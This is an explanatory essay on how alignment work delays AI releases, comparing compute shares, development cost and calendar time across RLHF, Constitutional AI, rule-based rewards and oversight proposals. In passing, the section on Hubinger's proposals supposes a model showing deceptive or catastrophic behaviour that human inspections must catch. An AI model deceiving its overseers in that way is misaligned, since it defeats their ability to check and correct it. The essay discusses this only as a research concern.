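# Calendar time and slower iteration as costs of AI alignment that compute figures leave out

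## What is the time cost of alignment, and how does it differ from other costs?

AI alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend. It requires money, computing power and staff. It also takes time, because people have to gather data, train the model, look for faults, correct them and check again before releasing the system. Some alignment researchers argue that this delay can decide the outcome of a race between developers. A developer may drop an alignment method that needs hardly any extra computing because it would delay release by a few months and let a rival launch first.

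The argument holds only if a rival is close behind and the alignment work is what causes the wait. If the model would have gone unused for those months anyway, because the developer lacked chips or a finished product to put it in, the method caused no delay.

### How developers build a model

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, developers build a general-purpose AI model in stages. Pretraining, the stage that uses the most computing, gives the model broad knowledge by training it on billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or audio. This takes weeks or months and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

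Post-training is all the training that comes after pre-training. Developers may fine-tune the model on examples of good answers, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs they want and penalises outputs they don't. One widely used form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People mark which of the model's outputs they prefer, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict those preferences, and the developers train the original model to score well with the reward model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates post-training as moderately demanding in computing and highly demanding in labour, though artificially generated data is reducing the labour. Developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until the model meets their specifications, so they can't know at the start how many rounds they will need.

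A compute share expresses the computing used for alignment as a percentage of a larger total, such as the computing used for pretraining or for everything the developer runs. If pretraining takes 100 units of computing and alignment training takes 2, the compute share is 2%, whether the alignment training lasts a week or half a year.

The time cost of a piece of alignment work is the amount by which it lengthens the project's critical path, the longest chain of steps that must follow one another. This chain determines the finish date, so the cost can be anything from nothing to the work's full duration. Suppose that after training a model, a developer needs five weeks to build the product around it, and testers spend three of those weeks checking the model for dangerous behaviour. Dropping the tests would not make the release any earlier. If the tests took seven weeks, they would become the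 longest chain and delay the release, but only by two weeks. Adding up all the weeks spent on safety will therefore overstate the delay. However, a step that occupies three people and uses almost no chips can still delay every step that depends on it.

### What "alignment tax" covers

The extra cost of making an AI system aligned, compared with building an equally capable system without that effort, is usually called the alignment tax. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*, an encyclopedia entry on a forum that hosts much of the field's discussion, lists developer time, extra computing and lost performance as possible forms. According to the entry, the tax can range from zero, where an aligned system performs as well as an unaligned one and nobody has a reason to deploy the latter, to a maximum, where aligning the system destroys all its usefulness. Real cases presumably lie in between, and for those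 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes between persuading companies and governments to pay the tax and finding methods that lower it.

Developer time in this list means labour, not calendar time. Ten engineers working for one week use as much developer time as one engineer working for ten weeks, but the single engineer finishes nine weeks later.

In machine learning papers the term has a much narrower meaning. Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, use it for the general abilities that a model loses when developers train it on human preferences. They average the model's scores on a set of benchmarks before that training, call the average C(before), do the same afterwards, and take the difference:

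F = C(before) − C(after)

A positive F means the model has forgotten something. The formula has no term for days, computing or wages. A method could reduce F to zero and still take a year to apply, so a reader who learns only that a technique "mitigates the alignment tax" can't tell how much delay it causes.

The idea that alignment takes extra time is older than most of this vocabulary. The reading list in EA Forum's *Alignment tax* includes *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, a February 2017 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly the full range of human abilities.) Yudkowsky compared a careful project with one that cuts every corner, assuming both had the same ideas and similar computing resources. He proposed that the careful project would by default need at least 50% more serial time, or two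 more years, whichever is less. He based this mainly on analogies with projects such as space probes and secure software, so the 50% is a judgement rather than a measurement. Because computing resources are similar in both projects, the comparison isolates the extra time the careful project has to spend on work done in sequence.

### Performance, cost and date

Three years later, *Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020), a post for the research group AI Impacts, clearly separated time from the other costs. Daniel Kokotajlo was asking how aligned AI systems might lose out to unaligned ones, and he found that people used "competitive" to mean several things. He calls a system performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks about as well as its rivals or better, cost-competitive if it costs less to build or operate than they do, and date-competitive if its makers can create it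 sooner than the rival systems, or not much later.

Kokotajlo's example of date-competitiveness sets it against cost and performance. One project is building a system that is twice as capable as its rival's and half the price, but that takes 100 days longer to build. That project loses because the scenario assumes that once a system reaches a certain level, it improves so fast that its owner gains a decisive advantage over everyone else. Kokotajlo did not present this as the most likely future, and in another of his scenarios, where the economy changes over decades, date-competitiveness is mostly irrelevant. The example therefore shows that time can outweigh cost and performance together, but not how often it does.

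Kokotajlo also rated some alignment proposals on the three scales, calling his ratings "mere hot takes". He rated value learning, which means training state-of-the-art systems to have human values, as very performance-competitive and pretty cost-competitive but not very date-competitive, because he expected it to be harder to get right and therefore slower to get working. The claim about time concerns methods like this, whose main drawback is delay.

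The definition counts a system as date-competitive if its makers *can* build it in time, but he later wondered whether the test should be whether they do. The two tests differ when the few leading projects are all cautious and choose to wait for a safer design. Under the first test, such a world need not have intense competition over dates, however large the benefit of arriving first.

### Hubinger's merger and what it hides

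Evan Hubinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, divided the costs differently. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) judges each proposal partly by its training competitiveness, which is whether a team with a reasonable lead could use the method without losing that lead entirely. A lead here is the time a rival would need to reach the leading developer's present capability. The other competitiveness criterion, performance competitiveness, is whether the finished system would do the jobs people want advanced AI for.

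Because the criterion is framed in terms of a lead, it already treats time as something a team can use up. *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn their lead*, a list that Nate Soares of the same institute wrote in July 2017, suggests how that might happen. Soares imagined a team that could push its system to dangerous capability within a year, then listed discoveries that might force it to stop and rebuild. The team might want alarms for certain kinds of reasoning but find the system's internal workings too opaque to monitor. It might find the parts so entangled that it has to separate them by hand or retrain the whole system, which would take many months. These cases are invented, and Soares later described the list as narrow and obviously the work of one person. Still, most of the setbacks on it would take months of redesign, which would barely show up in a compute share.

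Hubinger commented under Kokotajlo's post that training competitiveness broadly corresponds to cost- and date-competitiveness combined. He preferred his two categories because they show which part of a proposal needs work; one that fails on training competitiveness, for example, needs a better training process. Kokotajlo agreed that the correspondence basically holds, as long as the cost of running a system matters much less than the cost of creating it. But he thought cost and date were worth keeping separate, because one may matter far more than the other and the two vary independently. He suggested they might even be "mildly anti-correlated", since some schemes are already well worked out but would need enormous amounts of computing, while others are vague and would need a lot of tweaking and cautious testing but not much computing.

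Hubinger's paper has examples of both under one heading. One proposal trains a system by reinforcement learning in a complex simulated world designed to reward cooperation and honesty. He worries that such a world could be expensive to simulate, especially if the features that make it safe are the hard ones to simulate. This is largely a computing cost, which a rich enough developer can pay. Another proposal trains a model to imitate a human who has help from an earlier version of the model. At intervals, the human uses that help to inspect the new model for deceptive or catastrophic behaviour. Hubinger worries that the model might hardly ever pass. After each failure, the team has to fix the problem or find a new approach, and it can't set the number of failures in advance by budgeting for them. Hubinger then considers a variant that trains the model directly to pass the inspection, which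 could need far more oversight in total but also make a pass much more likely. A team short of money may well choose a different version from a team short of time, and the term "training competitive" doesn't distinguish the version that saves money from the one that saves time.

In the same discussion, Christiano also proposed merging performance and cost. He usually combines them into one figure, "competitive with X% overhead", because a developer can generally trade one for the other. For iterated distillation and amplification, the family of methods that includes the inspection proposal, he said the goal was an overhead of around 10%. Whether it would be date-competitive, he added, "depends on how fast you figure out how to do it." Even an overhead as low as 10% leaves out the years of research that might be needed before anyone can use the method.

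### Leike's three taxes

Jan Leike independently arrived at a similar division in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, written while he led the safety team at OpenAI, which was already selling aligned models.

A performance tax is any ability that the model loses through alignment. Leike would measure it by the extra computing the aligned model needs, when in use, to get back to the unaligned model's score. If it always has to produce two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. (He puts the tax at 40% if it needs four answers on a tenth of all tasks. Counted as in the first case, three extra answers on a tenth of the tasks would make it 30%.)

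A development tax is the effort and expense of aligning a model: researchers' time, pay for human feedback, and computing. Leike roughly guesses that for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained with RLHF to follow instructions, this tax was 5–20% of the cost of developing GPT-3. Most of it does not depend on the model's size, so the same effort would be a much smaller share of the cost of a much larger model.

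The time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time needed to turn a pretrained model into one aligned enough to use. By Leike's account, this took about nine months for GPT-3 and later fell to about three. Even without a race, each day spent on alignment loses sales if customers would already pay for the unaligned model.

The three vocabularies line up roughly as follows.

| What is at stake | Kokotajlo | Hubinger | Leike |
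|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the finished system | performance-competitive | performance competitiveness | performance tax |
| Expense of building it | cost-competitive | training competitiveness | development tax |
| Expense of running it | cost-competitive | outside training competitiveness | performance tax, if extra computing makes up for lost ability |
| Time until it is ready | date-competitive | training competitiveness | time-to-deployment tax |

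The last row fits less well than it appears to, because Leike measures time from the end of pretraining, while Kokotajlo measures the whole path to a finished system. A team that spends four months removing dangerous material from its data before pretraining may fall four months behind its rivals yet incur no time-to-deployment tax. The years of research that Christiano had in mind also fall outside that tax. Leike suggests counting the research community's general effort as part of the development tax on AGI, but that includes only the expense of the research, not the delay it causes.

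The other reason is that a tax compares an aligned model with the same developer's model left unaligned, whereas date-competitiveness compares it with what other developers are building. Suppose a method adds three months to a developer's critical path, and its rivals add no such delay. A developer six months ahead of its nearest rival would still release three months before it, but a developer with a one-month lead would release two months after it. The time-to-deployment tax is three months in both cases. If every rival had to use the same method, the order of release would not change.

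## Which steps of alignment take time that more computing cannot remove?

More chips speed up the steps that computers carry out. They don't reduce the time people take to write answers, compare them or agree on a policy, and they only slightly reduce the time researchers take to work out why the last attempt failed. RLHF involves all of this work, and most of its steps need the output of an earlier one, so the delays add up.

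### The seven steps of RLHF

Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* lists seven sequential steps. OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), has enough detail to show what takes time at each step.

| Step | What it waits for | Who does the work | What can overlap with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting prompts | Users of an earlier model, or people to invent requests | People | Pretraining |
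| Collecting demonstrations | Prompts and trained labellers | People | Pretraining |
| Supervised fine-tuning | The pretrained model and the demonstrations | Computers | Collecting more prompts |
| Collecting comparisons | Answers from the fine-tuned model | People | Other labellers' work on other prompts |
| Training the reward model | Comparisons | Computers | Collecting further comparisons |
| Reinforcement learning | The fine-tuned model and the reward model | Computers | Collecting further comparisons |
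| Human evaluation | The trained model | People | Building the product |

The first two steps can be done before the new model exists, so they needn't delay a release if the developer starts early enough. OpenAI took most of its prompts from customers who were trying out an earlier version of InstructGPT. The first version had no such customers, and people rarely typed instructions into plain GPT-3, so OpenAI asked its labellers to write some themselves. These labellers, about 40 contractors, also wrote the demonstrations, which are example answers for the model to imitate. OpenAI gave them a screening test, trained them, wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered their questions in a shared chat room.

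Collecting comparisons requires the model, because labellers are judging its answers. OpenAI sped up this step by asking labellers to rank four to nine answers at once instead of choosing between two. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36. A developer can also shorten the step by hiring more labellers, which takes money and management rather than more chips.

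Reinforcement learning is mostly computing, but its updates have to run in order. InstructGPT used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), in which the model answers a batch of prompts, a reward model scores the answers, and the algorithm adjusts the model slightly, then repeats the process with the adjusted version. Extra chips can make each update faster, but they can't start an update before the previous one finishes.

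OpenAI also moved back and forth between the steps in the list. It used reward model scores to choose its final fine-tuned model, although the reward model comes later in the list. Some of its comparisons came from models already trained with reinforcement learning.

### Why nine months became three

OpenAI cut its time-to-deployment tax from about nine months for GPT-3 to about three by late 2022. Leike attributes the drop to reusing much of the data and code, and doesn't mention extra computing. Most of the initial work doesn't have to be repeated. The first time, OpenAI had to build its RLHF software, find labellers and train the model, and each step typically needed some iteration and debugging.

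Leike gives only the totals, which don't show how much of the nine months was spent on labelling and how much on fixing faults. But they suggest that much of the delay came from doing something new.

Leike warns against extrapolating from this improvement. He expects the same techniques to stop working at some point on more capable models, and refining the existing process won't speed up the release of a model that needs a different one. His example is a model that does tasks so hard that people struggle to judge the results. Developers would then want AI systems to help with the judging, but when he wrote, they were still building the infrastructure to do this well. A developer in that position would again need the extra time that a first attempt takes, so three months would be a poor forecast of the delay.

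### How quickly human feedback goes stale

Even with the software in place, developers usually need several batches of human feedback. As the AI model improves, it produces answers unlike the ones people have compared, and the reward model's scores become less reliable. Developers then have to have people compare the new answers.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic retrained its assistants roughly once a week for about five weeks. In each round, crowdworkers compared responses from the latest assistants, and Anthropic trained new reward models and new assistants on the old and new comparisons together. The weekly rounds produced 22,000 comparisons, all about helpfulness, on top of some 140,000 collected earlier.

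To test whether the new data had helped only because there was more of it, Bai and colleagues trained two assistants on datasets of equal size, about 44,000 comparisons each. One dataset held only comparisons of answers from their earliest model. The other was an even mixture of those comparisons, ones from an intermediate stage and ones from the weekly rounds. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the assistant trained on the mixture. So, at least for helpfulness, waiting for people to judge newer answers gave the developer a benefit that it couldn't have got by collecting more judgements of old ones.

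Bai and colleagues ran most of their other experiments on the earlier data during the five weeks when the new comparisons were coming in, so whether the collection delayed anything depends on what else the team had to finish.

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a family of openly released models, describes more than 1.4 million comparisons of model answers, which labellers supplied in 14 weekly batches. Meta used them to train five successive RLHF versions of its chat model. A reward model can quickly lose accuracy when the chat model's answers change, so Meta considered it important to gather comparisons of the latest model's answers before each new round of tuning.

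According to the report, Meta ran PPO for 200 to 400 updates, and each update took about 330 seconds on the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters. One run therefore took 18 to 37 hours. Other computing included training reward models and generating many candidate answers, but Meta describes the chat model as the result of "several months of research". If each of the 14 batches took a week, the labelling alone took more than three months.

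Meta saved some human time by using its reward models to choose among the candidates at each stage and keeping human raters for the major versions. But people still had to notice some faults. The third version was worse than its predecessors at writing rhyming poems. Meta had been training each version only on answers sampled from the one before, and it fixed the problem by bringing back the best answers from all the earlier versions. Faster chips would have produced the third version sooner, but someone would still have had to read the poems and work out what had gone wrong.

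Developers continued to use repeated rounds after this generation of models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta put the next generation through six rounds of post-training, collecting new comparisons and examples in each. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes RLHF in commercial systems as an ongoing process in which teams keep updating the comparisons, test prompts, safety policies and reward models.

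### A schedule with ten times the computing

Suppose a developer has just finished pretraining and has done no work on any of the seven steps. Each step starts only when the previous one is finished. The durations here are invented.

| Step | Days | Days with ten times the computing for reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting prompts | 10 | 10 |
| Collecting demonstrations | 15 | 15 |
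| Supervised fine-tuning | 1 | 1 |
| Collecting comparisons | 15 | 15 |
| Training the reward model | 1 | 1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 5 | 0.5 |
| Human evaluation | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 57 | 52.5 |

Reinforcement learning now takes a tenth of the time, but the developer finishes only four and a half days earlier, a saving of about 8%. Giving all three computing steps ten times the chips would bring the total down to 50.7 days. If H is the number of days spent waiting for people, C the number of days of computing and s the factor by which extra chips speed the computing up, the total is

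T = H + C/s

Here H is 50 and C is 7, so no amount of computing brings the total below 50 days. The formula also assumes that ten times as many chips make reinforcement learning ten times faster, but the updates have to run one after another, so the real gain could well be smaller.

If the evaluation reveals a fault and the developer has to collect comparisons again, the second round adds 31 days at the original speed, or 26.5 days with the faster reinforcement learning. Avoiding a second round therefore saves far more time than the extra chips do.

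A developer can also save time by collecting its prompts and demonstrations during pretraining. In the example, it then finishes 32 days after pretraining ends instead of 57, with no extra chips. The example doesn't show how long these steps take at a real company. Under other assumptions, computing could take most of the time, as it would if reinforcement learning took two months and the developer already had the comparisons.

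### Letting an AI model give the feedback

The comparisons are an obvious place to save time. Starting in 2022, developers found ways to have AI models produce much of the feedback that people used to supply.

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) gives four motives for Anthropic's method of the same name, including reducing iteration time. Under ordinary RLHF, a developer that changes its mind about how the model should behave has to collect new human labels. With Constitutional AI, it can edit a written list of principles and have a model produce the labels again.

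The method has two phases. In the first, a model trained only to be helpful answers prompts designed to provoke harmful behaviour. The model then criticises its answer using one of the principles and rewrites it, repeating this several times, and the researchers fine-tune a pretrained model on the rewritten answers. In the second phase, the fine-tuned model produces pairs of answers, and an AI model picks the better of each pair according to a principle. These choices replace human comparisons for harmlessness. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to ones that Anthropic had trained on human labels for harmfulness.

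People still had to write roughly ten principles, compare answers for helpfulness, write the provocative prompts and judge the finished models. The researchers say they chose the principles in a "fairly ad hoc and iterative way" for research purposes, and that a larger set of stakeholders should redevelop them in future. Consulting those stakeholders would also take calendar time, though a developer could do it before the model is ready.

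OpenAI's rule-based rewards address the same problem with more detailed rules. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) write that human safety data is slow to collect and can go out of date when policies change. Unclear instructions cause further delay, because fixing the resulting errors often means labelling the data again. In one of their experiments, some labellers preferred answers that gave users at risk of self-harm a US suicide hotline number, which is no use to people in other countries.

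Their method breaks a policy down into simple statements, such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response is judgemental". A language model acting as a grader estimates how likely each statement is to be true of an answer. During reinforcement learning, the developers add these estimates to the score from a reward model that knows only about helpfulness:

total reward = helpfulness score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

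Each φ is a number derived from the grader's estimates, and each w is the weight given to that number. When the safety policy changes, the developers can rewrite the rules and refit the weights without asking people to compare thousands of answers again. On a measure that combines safety with usefulness, the method scored 97.1, against 91.7 for a model trained on human safety feedback. OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* reports that the company has used such rewards since the launch of GPT-4. It also notes that they are hard to apply to subjective tasks, such as writing a good essay.

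The researchers still labelled 518 answers themselves and used them to adjust the grader's instructions by hand. This was far less human labelling than for Sparrow, an earlier system that also used rules, which relied on more than 14,000 conversations that people had annotated. But the method needs an accurate grader. The largest model that Mu and colleagues tried judged the statements correctly about 94% of the time and the smallest about 44%, so a developer without a capable model to start from can't use this method.

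The paper also assumes that the relevant people have already deliberated and agreed on a policy, and it leaves how they do so out of scope. Reaching that agreement may be the slowest human step left, and neither a better grader nor a larger cluster resolves a disagreement about what a model should refuse.

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes teaching reasoning models the text of the safety rules. The developers first train a model to be helpful, with no safety data. They then show it the relevant rules, collect its reasoning and answers, remove the rules from the text and fine-tune the model on what remains, so that it learns to recall the rules without being shown them. Finally, they use reinforcement learning with a reward model that is given the rules. People write the rules, but they don't write or label any of the reasoning or answers. The process also needs prompts sorted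 by safety category. The safety training still takes several stages, but the time between them no longer depends on labellers.

Automated feedback also takes time, but more chips can shorten it. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) adds safety training between pretraining and fine-tuning. Generating the data for each size of model took about three to five days on a workstation with four graphics chips. On the same workstation, one fine-tuning run on a small model took about an hour and a half. A large developer could spread the same data generation over thousands of chips.

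In the invented schedule, suppose that the developer has collected its prompts and demonstrations in advance and that AI feedback reduces the 15 days of comparisons to one day of computing. The total falls from 32 days to 18. Eight of those days are now computing, so ten times the chips for every computing step would cut the total to 10.8 days, a saving of 40%. Once most of the labelling has gone, extra computing starts to matter for the date. Ten of the remaining days are human evaluation, which none of these three methods removes. (How long developers allow for testing before release is a separate matter from how they train.)

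### Post-training in 2026

Little of the InstructGPT recipe is still used in its original form. In mid-2026, Nathan Lambert and Finbarr Timbers, who both worked on post-training at the Allen Institute for AI, reviewed current practice in Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*. Lambert says that, as far as outsiders can tell, developers no longer use many human demonstrations. He thinks they probably still use some human preference data, but expects that artificially generated data plays a much bigger role.

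Several developers now train a set of specialist models, for example one for mathematics and one for coding, and then merge them. They do this by having a general model write its own answers and training it to match, word by word, what the relevant specialist would have predicted. DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra each used more than ten specialists. Different teams can train the specialists at the same time, so a developer with enough staff and chips can do in parallel what used to be one long run. But merging can't start until the specialists are ready, and Nemotron's developers went through the whole process twice. GLM-5's developers instead apply reinforcement learning in three successive stages, for reasoning, for acting as an agent and for general behaviour.

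Some training stages are hard to reorder. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, fine-tuning on examples comes before reinforcement learning because reinforcement learning can only reward good attempts that the model already makes sometimes. In one case, the model had to train on a few hundred well-formed examples before its attempts included the mix of passes and failures that reinforcement learning could use. According to the guide, developers often skip preference training for reasoning and agent tasks because a program can check the results. This removes the wait for human comparisons on those tasks. But a program that checks whether code passes its tests can't detect whether a refusal was needlessly judgemental, so alignment still needs someone to write rules or supply judgements.

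*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually precise timeline for one of the Allen Institute's own models, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, instead of a single cost in dollars. About 56 days passed between the start of training and the evaluation of the finished model, on a cluster of 1,024 chips. Pretraining and the stages that extend it took about 47 of those days, and post-training took about nine. The team ran each post-training stage several times to find good settings. Reinforcement learning took about five days, including at least one spent on stability problems.

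Ettinger and colleagues point out that the nine-day figure for post-training mostly reflects applying a finished recipe. It leaves out substantial changes and research ideas, which could have made the timeline considerably longer. Timbers puts the turnaround at nine months, counting from the release of DeepSeek R1, the reasoning model that set the standard at the start of 2025. Lambert recalls that the work was close to being too complex for the institute to organise. Most of this effort went into making the model better at mathematics, coding and following instructions, so it can't all be attributed to alignment, but it shows how much of a post-training project can lie outside the final runs.

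After the first release, the team continued its best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days on 224 chips to produce an improved model. Lambert writes in his textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), that the extra training was substantial more for the time it took than for the total computing it used. The run took this long without waiting for human labellers, so replacing people with automatic graders doesn't by itself make post-training fast.

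### Methods for work that people cannot easily judge

Leike's warning was about models whose work people can't evaluate unaided. Three well-known proposals for training such models are iterated amplification, recursive reward modelling and debate. Hubinger compares versions of all three. Training would have to wait for people at different points in each.

Iterated amplification, in which a model learns to imitate a person who has help from its previous version, needs people in every round. Different people can answer different questions at once, but a round cannot begin until the previous round's model exists. The version with inspections also requires human work to inspect the model being imitated whenever it changes. If each round took two weeks of human work, ten rounds would take 20 weeks even with unlimited computing. Hubinger mentions that the model can stand in for the person on a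 fixed share of the questions, or more often when it is confident of the answer. This would reduce the number of answers people must give, but not the number of inspections.

Recursive reward modelling is more like ordinary RLHF. People give feedback on what a model does, with help from a model they trained earlier in the same way. They don't have to demonstrate the task, and Hubinger thinks feedback could be much easier to obtain than demonstrations, and more reliable. If developers train each assistant before the next, the schedule contains one full cycle of human feedback per assistant. "Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling", which proposed the method, describes this sequence because it is easier to understand, but suggests that training all the assistants together might make more sense in practice. That would remove many of the waits between cycles, though people would still have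 to supply the feedback.

In debate, two copies of a model argue opposite sides of a question, a human judge picks the winner, and reinforcement learning rewards the winning arguments. This doesn't need a succession of assistants, but it does need human judgements. Reinforcement learning through self-play has worked well in games such as Go and StarCraft, where a computer can play and score the games on its own. Relying on a human judge greatly reduces the number of debates that a model can learn from. More judges could work in parallel, but the model can't learn from a batch of debates until the judges have decided it.

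These proposals specify procedures but not timetables, so we can't tell from them how long each procedure would take. A method that learns from few judgements might need less human time than RLHF. For debate, Hubinger suggests training a separate model to predict the human judge's decisions and then letting the debaters practise against that model, which would remove the human from most of the training. He adds that this could raise safety problems of its own.

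## Do comparisons by compute share understate the cost?

Comparisons by compute share understate the cost of aligning InstructGPT by a wide margin if all the months OpenAI spent on it count as delay. Some of those months probably shouldn't count, because GPT-3 was hard to use and OpenAI would have needed time to improve the product anyway.

### One project on three scales

OpenAI measured the computing in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second for a whole day. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, pretraining the largest GPT-3 took 3,640 of them. Fine-tuning that model on demonstrations took 4.9, and reinforcement learning took 60, so the compute share was

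(4.9 + 60) / 3,640 ≈ 1.8%

Each of the two smaller figures covers one final run. OpenAI also paid for experimental runs, the reward model and the labelling, and the paper describes the total only as "a fraction" of what GPT-3 cost. The reward model adds little compute. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) estimates that training it took about a hundred-thousandth as much compute as pretraining. The experimental runs could add much more, since each step of the process usually needed some debugging.

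Leike's rough guess of 5–20% of GPT-3's development cost also covers software, labellers and the researchers' own work. That range is about three to eleven times the compute share. The two percentages have different denominators, though, because GPT-3's development cost presumably included salaries and failed runs as well as the final training run.

Suppose pretraining GPT-3 took 30 days (an invented figure). The same chips could then have completed both of InstructGPT's final runs in about 13 hours. The nine months is roughly 500 times as long.

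| Scale | Cost of InstructGPT | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | 1.8% of GPT-3's pretraining | Two final training runs |
| Development cost | 5–20% of GPT-3's, a rough guess | Software, labellers, researchers and computing |
| Calendar time | About nine months, later about three | All the steps from pretrained model to release, including debugging |

### Converting a delay into computing

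A share of compute and a delay in months can't be compared until they are in the same unit. One way to convert the delay is to estimate how much more compute a rival can put into a new model while the developer waits.

Suppose that the computing used to train the most advanced models grows by a factor of G each year. A model finished d months from now will then have had G^(d/12) times as much training computing as one finished today. If a developer finishes training a model today but releases it d months late, its shortfall against a brand-new rival is

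shortfall = 1 − G^(−d/12)

With G = 4 and a three-month delay, the delayed model has used about 29% less compute than its rival.

Fourfold annual growth is a reasonable assumption for a fast-growing developer. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, cites Anthropic's accounts, which show that the company spent $5.56 billion on computing and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, four times the $1.39 billion it had spent in the same quarter of 2025. Gan calls this a fast case because Anthropic was among the fastest-growing developers and because spending is not the same as physical computing.

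There are two reasons to think that G could be lower. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used around 10–15% of the world's working AI computing at the end of 2025. The leading developers have been able to grow faster than the world's supply by taking a larger share of it, and once they hold most of it, their growth will depend more on how quickly manufacturers make chips. A developer can also spend more on computing without putting more into each model. According to a forum post, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, Anthropic has stated that its frontier models mostly used no more than 10²⁶ operations each, including reinforcement learning. (A reply points out that the statement was about most of the Claude models released in 2026, so the largest may have used more.)

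The shortfall depends heavily on G:

| Growth per year | One month late | Three months late | Nine months late |
|---|---|---|---|
| G = 2 | 6% | 16% | 41% |
| G = 4 | 11% | 29% | 65% |

The conversion also works in reverse. If alignment adds a fraction c to the computing needed, the delay that would cost as much is

d = 12 × ln(1 + c) / ln G

With G = 4, InstructGPT's 1.8% is equivalent to about five days. The top of Leike's range, 20%, is equivalent to about seven weeks if we treat all of that spending as compute. OpenAI's three-month delay would outweigh either. With G = 2, though, 20% is equivalent to just over three months, about the same as OpenAI's delay.

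These results assume that rivals release new models continually and don't lose the same months themselves, and that the finished model stays unchanged while it waits. The formula also counts only computing. If better training methods doubled what each unit of computing could achieve every year (another invented figure), the effective growth factor would rise from 4 to 8, and the shortfall after three months would be 41% instead of 29%.

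However, the developer's own researchers keep working during the delay. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) discusses this for deliberate slowdowns. If regulators hold up training runs but researchers keep finding better methods, a "software overhang" of unused improvements builds up, and progress may jump when training resumes. The same could happen after an alignment delay. A developer that releases one model three months late may still have its next model ready on the original date, in which case the shortfall lasts for only part of one generation.

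### What published compute shares leave out

Developers have started to publish compute shares, partly because outsiders can check them. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes Anthropic's view that computing is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. Nobody has proposed an equally simple way to audit how long safety work delayed a model.

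The figures in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* come from one week in July 2026. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), about 6% of the computing that Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety research. Counting only the work that AI models carried out, the share was about 12%. Anthropic considers these figures conservative because they leave out work that improves both safety and capability, and the classifiers it runs as safeguards. It also warns that the share doesn't directly measure the effort that goes into safety, because safety research usually needs less computing than training a frontier model.

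Regular disclosures would give outsiders data from more than a single week. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies log all their computing jobs, sort them by purpose and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an outside auditor to check them. Their sample disclosure assigns 64% of a company's computing to capability research, 19% to serving customers, 4% to classifiers that detect misuse and 4% to research with little effect on capability. Another 7% is idle, and the remaining 2% serves customers but also produces results that the company trains on. Dean and Larsen label this an example, so the percentages are not estimates for any company.

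In the invented example, the 4% for other research is a share of all the company's computing. The same amount is about 6% of research computing alone.

Dean and Larsen want the disclosures in order to slow AI development by moving computing away from capability research, so they count any work that improves capability as capability research, even if it also improves safety. A company would probably have to count much of its RLHF this way, since RLHF makes models more useful. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, take a similar approach. They would rather classify harmless work as capability research than let capability research be classified as something else, and they treat activities that need little computing as negligible. This makes sense for a rule meant to limit AI progress, but someone who used the same accounts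 to judge the burden of alignment would almost entirely miss a month of human evaluation, which uses very little computing.

The old ratio for InstructGPT is also harder to apply now because developers use reinforcement learning for more purposes. OpenAI used it to make GPT-3 follow instructions, but developers now also use it to teach mathematics, coding and long tasks. If a developer uses ten times as much compute to train a model on mathematics problems, post-training's share of the total rises, but the model is no better aligned. Anthropic's limit of 10²⁶ operations includes both pretraining and reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show how the company divides compute between them.

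The Allen Institute's Olmo 3 better shows how far compute and calendar time can diverge in recent reinforcement learning. The team's extra 21 days of reinforcement learning used about a fifth as many chips as the original 56-day project. If the chips were alike and all in use throughout, the extension added about 8% to the compute and 38% to the calendar time. It didn't delay the first release, which had already happened, but a team that insisted on the extra training before releasing anything would have waited three more weeks.

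### Choosing what to compare the aligned model with

Leike's time-to-deployment tax starts when pretraining ends. To treat all of it as delay, we have to assume that the developer could otherwise have sold the raw model that day and that customers would have wanted it.

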